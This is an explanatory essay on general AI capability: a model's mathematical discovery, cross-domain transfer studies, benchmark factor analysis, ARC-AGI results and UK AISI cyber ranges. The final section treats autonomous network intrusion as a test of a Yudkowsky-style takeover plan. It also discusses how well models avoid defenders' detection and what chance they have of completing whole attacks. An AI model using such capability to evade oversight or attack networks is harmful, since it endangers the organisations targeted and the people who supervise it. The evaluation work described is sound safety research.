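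Several of the ingredients were already in use on related problems. Alon and colleagues trace the sorting argument to earlier work by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, among others. Mathematicians had used similar towers of fields in coding theory and in the study of how densely spheres can be packed. Those subjects naturally involve many dimensions, whereas this problem is about a flat plane. So the model extended known tools to a problem where they had seemed irrelevant.

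According to Bloom, nobody had done it before because the solver had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something that nearly everyone believed, think it worthwhile to generalise the grid, and know the relevant number theory well. Few people met all four conditions. Sawin adds that with any single field, the obvious generalisation gives exactly Erdős's bound, so someone who tried a few fields would see no sign that the choice mattered. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but he found the idea forbidding and made no progress.

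Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, he suggests looking for a counterexample, generalising the best known construction, and trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. An expert might need more hints, but Gowers suspects the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related conjecture. Such hints serve as waypoints in a plan. By this measure, the model found a moderately short route between two fields, one that few people had reason to explore.

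Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group with the same expertise as the nine authors would have found a counterexample if someone had brought it together and asked for one, but nobody had a reason to. Four separate experts might likewise never have thought of the plan to buy milk. The model combined the necessary knowledge in one place and could pursue an unlikely idea.

Its chain of thought supports this account. Alon and colleagues quote a passage in which the model considers whether the algebraic complexity of some arrangements might lead to counterexamples, and concludes that "Number fields deserve a closer look." According to Shankar, it went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, mostly in search of a counterexample, and worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. The model therefore made the connection through a long written search, which is very different from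 the instant joining that two-hop tests measure.

Wood also warns against judging by successes alone, since the result leaves out the times a model claims a proof and is wrong. She notes that the model's paper does not cite closely related earlier work. That makes it harder to tell how much of the connection the model made itself and how much it learned from people who had nearly made it.

### The objection that models had made no connections

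The result bears on a question that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been asking for some time. In the version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), he asked why models that had memorised almost all human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He said a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for instance, that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the post, had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked. By 2025 he was less sure.

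The unit distance proof refutes the claim that models had never made such a connection. It also gives some support to Tabarrok's joke, since the discovery came when OpenAI gave a general-purpose model a list of open problems. It now looks unlikely that models made no earlier discoveries because their memorised knowledge was too inert to combine across fields. If that were the reason, more time to reason in writing would not have produced this proof.

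Part of Patel's objection still holds, because his imagined person notices the cure without being asked, while OpenAI's model had a precise question to answer. Unlikely connections are also easier to try in mathematics, where experts or software can check a proof. Swanson's idea about fish oil needed a clinical trial, and a model that proposed thousands of such links would mostly create work for other people. In June 2026 Patel was still discussing with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether AI can find hidden connections between fields.

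The essayist Gwern suggests that chatbots don't make unprompted discoveries because they work only when given a task, whereas people's minds wander between tasks. He proposes a model that "daydreams" by repeatedly picking two concepts from its memory, looking for a link between them, and passing anything promising to a second process that judges it. Most of the computing power would go to pairs with no useful link. Gwern suggests that the few useful results could become training data for later, cheaper models, which would then learn the connections as ordinary facts instead of having to search for them.

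## Does skill in one domain carry over to another?

A planner that can work out how two fields connect still has to be competent in both. It can gain that competence through coverage, where developers train it in every domain, or through transfer, where learning something in one domain makes it better in another. DeepMind's multi-task network Gato relied mostly on coverage.

A system can get a high average score across domains by training on all of them or by carrying skill over from some to the others. Suppose one system has trained on ten domains and another on only three of them, and both score 80% in all ten. The first might score close to zero in an eleventh domain that is new to both, but the second has already done well in seven domains it wasn't trained on.

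General skill is harder to distinguish from familiarity with a domain in general-purpose models, because their training data touches nearly every subject people write about and developers publish little about its contents. A model that drafts a good rental agreement may have applied a general skill, or it may have been trained on thousands of rental agreements. The difference doesn't matter for many plans, but it starts to matter when a plan reaches a step that the training data didn't cover.

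Researchers can measure transfer directly by training a model further in one domain and comparing its scores in another domain before and after.

### Mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model trained to predict text but not yet to reason. They trained four copies, each on 5,000 problems from a single domain. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles came in 36 types. Each copy wrote eight answers to each problem, and reinforcement learning made the more successful answers more likely.

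The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The copies improved at mathematics whichever domain they were trained on, and problems about liars helped almost as much as mathematics problems. Logic and puzzle skills, by contrast, improved mainly with data from the same domain. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier training had included a lot of mathematics, so almost any training in reasoning helped it use that knowledge, but had included much less about problems with liars.

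If they are right, much of the gain in mathematics was not new skill. A 2025 experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues also suggests this. They rewarded an earlier Qwen model at random, and its score on the same mathematics test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families, so results from Qwen models alone are a weak basis for general claims about transfer.

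Each science question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, yet the copies started at between 8% and 11%. They must often have failed to give a usable answer. The copies trained on mathematics (20%) and logic (22%) still scored below guessing, so their gains may reflect only learning to finish an answer in the right form. Only the copies trained on science (37%) and puzzles (29%) ended above guessing.

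Training in a second domain can also reduce skill in the first. In a separate evaluation, a copy trained only on science scored 38% in science, but further training on mathematics cut this to 25%. A copy trained on mathematics and then science scored 41% in science. A copy trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 64% in logic, compared with 88% for a copy trained only on logic.

Mixing the three subjects worked much better. The copy trained on the mixture scored 80% in mathematics, 40% in science and 95% in logic, while the three specialists scored 83%, 38% and 88% in their own subjects. One small network could therefore cover all three domains with little loss in accuracy, and training on the other two subjects improved its logic score.

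### Learning from rewards and learning from examples

Earlier studies of transfer seemed to contradict each other. Some found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved models in other domains, while others found that it reduced the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile these results by training two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, in two ways.

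In the first, they used reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. In the second, the models learned to imitate 40,000 worked solutions by a larger Qwen model. The researchers then ran 18 tests, 14 of them outside mathematics. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: imitation | Qwen: rewards | Gemma: before | Gemma: imitation | Gemma: rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
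| Mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Reasoning about plans (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| Use of software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

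Qwen learned far more contest mathematics from imitation than from rewards, but imitation also lowered its scores on more tests outside mathematics. Of those 14 tests, imitation raised Qwen's score on 4 and lowered it on 10, and it lowered Gemma's on all 14. Rewards raised Qwen's score on 8 and lowered it on 6, while they raised Gemma's on 4 and lowered it on 10. Training on the same mathematics problems improved Qwen's reasoning about plans but worsened Gemma's.

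Some of the losses are probably poor evidence of lost skill. After imitation, both models scored exactly 0% on HaluEval, where the answer is yes or no and guessing would get about half right. A model can only do that badly if its answers are no longer in the form that the scoring program accepts.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. Suppose a model tries algebra on 20% of problems, searches through all the cases on 30%, and extends an apparent pattern on 50%. Algebra and search solve the training problems, but extending the pattern doesn't. Reinforcement learning removes the failing strategy and keeps the other two in their original proportion, so the model uses algebra 40% of the time and search 60%. If the model instead imitates a teacher who always uses algebra, it learns to use only algebra.

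| What a new task requires | Before training | After rewards | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Search | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| Extending a pattern | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the chance that the model picks a strategy that works. In general, after training with rewards, this chance is

P(favoured and works) / P(favoured)

where "favoured" means that the strategy did best on similar training problems, and both probabilities come from the original model. For search, that gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Transfer is then a matter of fit. Mathematics training helps with a new task if the habits it strengthens happen to suit that task, and hurts if they crowd out the ones it needs.

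The proof assumes a fixed list of strategies and training that runs to its limit, so it describes an idealised model. To test it on a real model, the researchers compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. About 13% of the later solutions used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts at that question. However, a strategy that the original model chose 2% of the time would have a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts, so many of these solutions may use strategies that the original model already had but rarely used.

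The account also explains why studies disagreed about whether training widens or narrows what a model can do. On several mathematics tests, training made Qwen more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but it solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts because it no longer used strategies that had occasionally worked. On BoxNet, a planning task at which Qwen had rarely succeeded, the proportion solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% because training strengthened a rare strategy that worked.

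Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, found a similar contrast when they divided reasoning into five skills: calculating, listing all the cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and checking for errors. Models trained with rewards stayed fairly even across the five. Models trained by imitation tended to improve at one skill, often calculating or checking, but fell below their starting level at simulating and listing cases. Getting worse at simulation would hurt a planner, which has to simulate what its actions will lead to. Neither method improved performance much on tasks outside reasoning.

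Imitation can narrow a model's abilities even within one subject. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to imitate counterexamples to false mathematical statements. The model recognised 27% of true theorems before this training and none afterwards, because it produced a supposed counterexample to every statement. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid counterexamples then raised the figure to about 65%, although every statement in that training was also false.

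### Games, mathematics and code

Games might teach more transferable skills than written problems do, since a player has to act, see what happens and adjust. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) built more than 360 game tasks that show the board as a grid of text symbols. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 coding problems. They then tested all three on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated exercises in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs.

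| Training | Score on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Code | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

Playing games improved a model's answers to written questions by seven points. The game-trained copy's lead over the mathematics-trained copy is less certain. The 95% interval for that lead is 0.4 to 2.0 points, but it accounts only for the choice of problems, not for chance variation in training, and each score comes from a single trained copy. Reasoning Gym also includes games, which may favour the copy that had practised on games. The changes were inconclusive on two tests less similar to the training, MathArena (mathematics competitions) and SWE-bench (repairing real software).

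In all these experiments, when a model had not already trained on much text about a domain, most of its improvement there came from that domain's own data. In Yang's experiment, training on puzzles raised puzzle scores by 27 points, and training on any other subject raised them by no more than 4. This suggests that general-purpose models are broad more because their training covers many subjects than because skill transfers between them. The evidence is limited, though, because the models were small and the added training was short. The most important transfer may happen earlier, while a model learns to predict text on every subject at once, and the comparison is hard to run at that stage.

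### A general factor in test scores

Comparisons of many finished models provide more evidence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and proposed that a single general factor, g, accounted for this. Researchers have since applied his method, factor analysis, to language models.

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that would account for the correlations between tests. In its simplest form, the score of model i on test j is

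x = λ × g + e

where g is the model's general ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and e is everything specific to this model and this test. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of tests that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If ten tests all have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, this first component captures (1 + 9 × 0.7) / 10 = 73% of the variation. If the tests are unrelated, it captures only 10%.

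For language models, the first component accounts for most of the variation in test scores. David Ilić reported in 2023 that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation on two public leaderboards, the larger of which covered 1,232 models. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues put the figure at nearly 80% for a set of standard tests, and found that three components together accounted for about 97%. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that scores on tests in different domains typically correlated at about 0.7, not much lower than scores on tests within one domain. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI also identified a second, smaller dimension, on which models scored high if they were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness", after the Anthropic models that showed it most clearly.

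In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) described them better than a single factor did.

Even a very large general factor would not demonstrate transfer. Imagine many companies that each build ten separate narrow programs, one for each of ten tests. The programs share nothing, so what one learns cannot help another, but a company with more money builds ten better ones. If budgets account for 70% of the variation on every test and luck accounts for the rest, the correlations between tests are 0.7 and the first component captures 73% of the variation, exactly as before.

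Real models differ in much the same way. A company that buys more computing power usually also collects more data in every domain, and many companies train on the same public text. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the main component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac therefore suggested in 2024 that the factor might reflect achievement (what a model has been taught) more than intelligence. The size of the factor also depends on which models are in the sample. It will be large if the sample includes both very old and very new models, because the new ones are better at nearly everything.

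In people, a general factor can exist alongside poor transfer. Their test scores correlate across subjects, but Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed many studies of mental training and found that practice rarely helps with anything very different from what people practised. For example, the apparent benefit of chess lessons to children's mathematics largely disappears when the comparison group does another engaging activity.

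### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that tests of skill don't measure intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differed from the old. By this standard, AlphaZero's 44 million training games count against it, because a strong human player learns from a tiny fraction of that number.

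Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each one shows a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a solver gains little by memorising other puzzles.

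A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts, while language models without reasoning training scored 0% and reasoning models scored in single digits. The foundation also runs a yearly competition for programs that work on limited hardware. In 2025 it drew 1,455 teams, and the best result was 24%, at a cost of about $0.20 per task (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

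A year later, the winner scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one highly ranked entry works. Several agents, all running the same compressed open model, separately write candidate programs to transform the grids and test them on the examples. Another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Frieder attributes the score to many small improvements rather than any one idea.

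High scores on a well-known test such as ARC could again be due to coverage in the training data. In late 2025 ARC's organisers noticed that Google's Gemini 3, given grids of bare numbers, referred to the numbers by the colours ARC uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training, so it was familiar with this kind of puzzle even though the individual puzzles in the scored set were new to it.

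### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games in March 2026. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to try actions, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize (2026) reported at launch that people could solve all the games and that the best AI scored 0.26%. The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as whether it wins. Semafor reported that Chollet thought at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI).

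The improvement came within six months. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of up to 99.9% for the model. The result depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

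| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the higher score to the harness and adds that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. The harness clearly mattered more than the amount of reasoning, but it supplied no knowledge of the games. It kept the model from losing track of what it had already worked out, so the problem-solving skill was still the model's own.

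An earlier dispute was about the same difference. The Decoder explains that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI said Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when it could keep its reasoning.

ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It wrote compact notes on the position of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. In a further test, Astra could run its own code. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened in the game.

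Astra cost more than people. Participants earned about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each they completed, or roughly $18 for a solved game. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid people for more than 1,000 solved games, far more than the test contains. Most of the human fee pays for time. The energy a participant's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

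By November several models had reached the top of the test, as ARC Prize's *Results* records.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
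| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

A high score on the grid puzzles did not guarantee a high score on the games. Claude Opus 5 was within four points of Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-2 but 67 points behind it on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in harness account for part of the gap, as GPT-5.6's results show. Still, if a single general factor predicted nearly every score, gaps this large would not occur, so inferring a rule from examples must be at least partly a separate skill from exploring.

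The results are the best evidence so far that general-purpose models can learn an unfamiliar domain from little experience. They only partly fit Chollet's definition, because the action count measures experience within a game, while his definition also accounts for what a system knew beforehand. Astra had been trained on far more text than any human player has read, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much practice on similar games its training included.

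ARC Prize itself does not call Astra an AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, was impressed that Astra built explicit models of the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the robustness of that ability the key question and expected trouble with open-ended tasks. Results on Craftax, a much longer survival game with nine floors to explore, give some support to his caution. Astra earned 51.4% of the maximum reward in the one run that Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried, far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 15.8% but well short of mastery.

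### A profile of ten abilities

A single number also doesn't show which abilities a system lacks. In *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they chose ten broad abilities based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from decades of factor analysis. They weighted the abilities equally, at 10 points each, and scored two OpenAI models.

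| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57 combines full marks in two abilities with zero in another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits the power of the whole. The total doesn't reflect this limit because it weights all abilities equally, so a gain in vision adds as much as an equal first gain in long-term memory. The scores also don't show whether learning in one ability helps with another, since a developer could raise all of them by training a system on each ability in turn.

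The scores are for models that are now more than a year old. Based on ARC-AGI-3, the leading models of late 2026 would probably score above 7 on reasoning about new problems. The zero for storing memories, however, means that GPT-5 could not carry what it learned in one session into the next, the way a new employee does in the first week on the job.

Developers can work around this by giving a model a very long text to refer back to, or files in which to keep notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strong ability to disguise a missing one. The agents that Frieder describes for ARC-AGI-3 work this way. They never train on the games they face. Instead, they record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that remain available when their working text runs out. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a single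 graphics processor. In a game that lasts a few hours, good notes can evidently replace much of long-term memory. A plan that takes months would produce far more notes, and the agent would have to find the right one each time.

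## Hardware, networks and security: the argument's own example tested

Breaking into a company's computer network can take human experts days, and what they learn about one machine often determines what they can do on the next. Such a break-in is therefore a practical test of the ability Yudkowsky illustrated with his phone-signal plan. Researchers test AI agents in cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent can attack without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has built several.

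### Separate skills and whole attacks

Many security tests for AI cover one skill at a time. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains, so success at separate challenges doesn't show that a model could carry out a whole attack.

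Each step in a range creates the conditions for a later one, as in the chain from a chess move to a carton of milk. The agent needs to know how networks are structured, how software fails, and how computers control access. It also has to notice when a discovery in one of these areas is useful in another.

Models have become very good at the separate skills. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the isolated security tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than expected from this trend. With enough computing power, GPT-5.5 could solve all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert at least eight hours.

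Yet GPT-5.5 completed a whole simulated attack in only 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a person longer than any of the isolated tasks, so its length may explain part of the lower success rate. Even so, a model can have strong separate skills and still usually fail to complete a plan that combines them.

### The Last Ones

The range that GPT-5.5 attempted, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The Decoder reports that it has about 20 machines in four sections. AISI built a 32-step route into it, grouped into nine milestones. The agent starts with no login details and has to gain control of the whole network.

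*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its early ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The table combines the paper's results with those AISI published in April 2026. The limit is the number of tokens a model could process in one attempt.

| Model | Token limit | Average steps completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 |
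| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 |

Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and requires no technical skill from the operator. Progress was roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, a 59% gain would be about 5.8 steps, which is consistent with its average of 16 at the higher limit.

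Opus 4.6, an older model, would need nearly 70 billion tokens to average 32 steps and finish the range, assuming that it kept gaining 5.8 steps for each tenfold increase in tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack within 100 million tokens, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined how five models performed on this range with a limit of 100 million tokens. Three were still improving when they reached the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving earlier, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. A newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high score.

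A record of this length doesn't fit into a model's working text. In their main experiments, which didn't cover security, McFadyen and colleagues had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. Such an agent has to judge what will matter later. If a summary omits a detail about one machine, the agent may be unable to use that detail when it reaches another.

AISI's estimates of how long a human expert would need are rough. The paper gives 14 hours for completing The Last Ones, while the later blog post on Mythos Preview gives 20. The number of steps is therefore a safer basis for comparing models than hours of human work.

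AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the sections with ordinary computer systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it understood industrial equipment.

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), by the summer the ability to break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish was no longer limited to a small group of closed models.

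### How reliable each step has to be

If each step independently has the same chance p of success, the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. For The Last Ones, n is 32.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Three completions in 10 attempts therefore imply a success rate of about 96% at each step, and six in 10 imply about 98%. To double its chance of finishing, a model must cut its failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%. A small improvement in each skill can therefore make it look as if a new ability has suddenly appeared.

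These estimates are imprecise because they come from few attempts. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could plausibly have a true success rate between 7% and 65%, which corresponds to a per-step rate between 92% and 99%. Chance alone could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence that it had improved.

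The steps also differ in difficulty. AISI's paper equates the best run, which completed 22 steps, with about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need. That is roughly 16 minutes per completed step and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. A model could be close to perfect on the early steps and much less reliable on the late ones.

Retries matter even more. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success each time it tries a step and can tell when it has failed.

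| Tries allowed at each step | Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 2 | 91% | 5% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 42% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 93% |

An agent that often makes mistakes can therefore complete a long plan if it notices them and tries something else. The 96% for Mythos Preview includes any such recoveries, so its success rate on a first try may have been much lower.

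However, the calculation assumes that each try is independent of the others. An agent that fails because it doesn't know something may fail in the same way every time. A mistaken belief about the network can also make many later steps fail, and a useful discovery can make several of them easier. Testing an agent's skills separately and multiplying the results is therefore not a reliable way to estimate its chance of completing a plan.

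Failed tries also have few consequences in The Last Ones, because it has no active defenders and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would set off security alerts. If the agent in the example can retry without limit, but each failed try has a 5% chance of alerting defenders who then lock it out, its success rate at each step is 0.7 / (1 − 0.3 × 0.95) = 97.9%, and its chance of finishing is 51%. If the chance of an alert is 10% per failed try, its chance of finishing falls to 26%.

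Yudkowsky's AI had the same problem, since people who noticed what it was doing would try to stop it. Tests from the first half of 2026 suggest that models were weak at avoiding detection. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which describes another set of realistic ranges, reports that the systems of the time left warning signs when they faced defences. They also struggled with long chains of steps after getting into a network, and their results varied greatly between runs. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that in March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also considered attacks by AI models fairly easy to detect.

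### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took five months. The network has separate sections for offices, network management and research. Its defences include a dedicated computer for administrators, protection of internal traffic and software that looks for attacks on individual machines.

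The main difference from The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route through the network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find a way through a network that had undergone a security review. This removes a weakness of the earlier range, where a solution existed because the designers had put it there. The model also gets much less help than planners do in tests such as stacking blocks, where the task description lists every relevant fact and possible action.

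The models began on a computer connected to the network and had no login details. Their objective was to gain administrative control of the research section, and they received no further guidance. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
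| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million AISI allowed earlier models on the easier range.

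Twelve successes in a row are also much better evidence of reliability than three in ten. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. To complete a plan with 32 independent steps even 78% of the time, a model would need a success rate of more than 99% at each step.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models drew on knowledge of cryptography, how computers exchange messages, and how operating systems work internally. AISI's technical report describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, and says they "combined what they learned across systems". AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

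That remark is the closest match in these tests to what Yudkowsky described. An agent that knew each subject but kept its discoveries separate would have struggled to find a route that nobody had laid out for it. The Astra models also had to learn facts about this network that their training could not have contained, so they combined general knowledge from training with evidence gathered during the attack.

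The security company Irregular found a much smaller difference between the two generations of model when it tested individual skills. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. These tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy, but a modest lead in separate skills could accompany a result of 11 successes to none, because small failure rates compound over a long chain of steps. If each of 32 independent steps had a 94% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed only 14% of the time.

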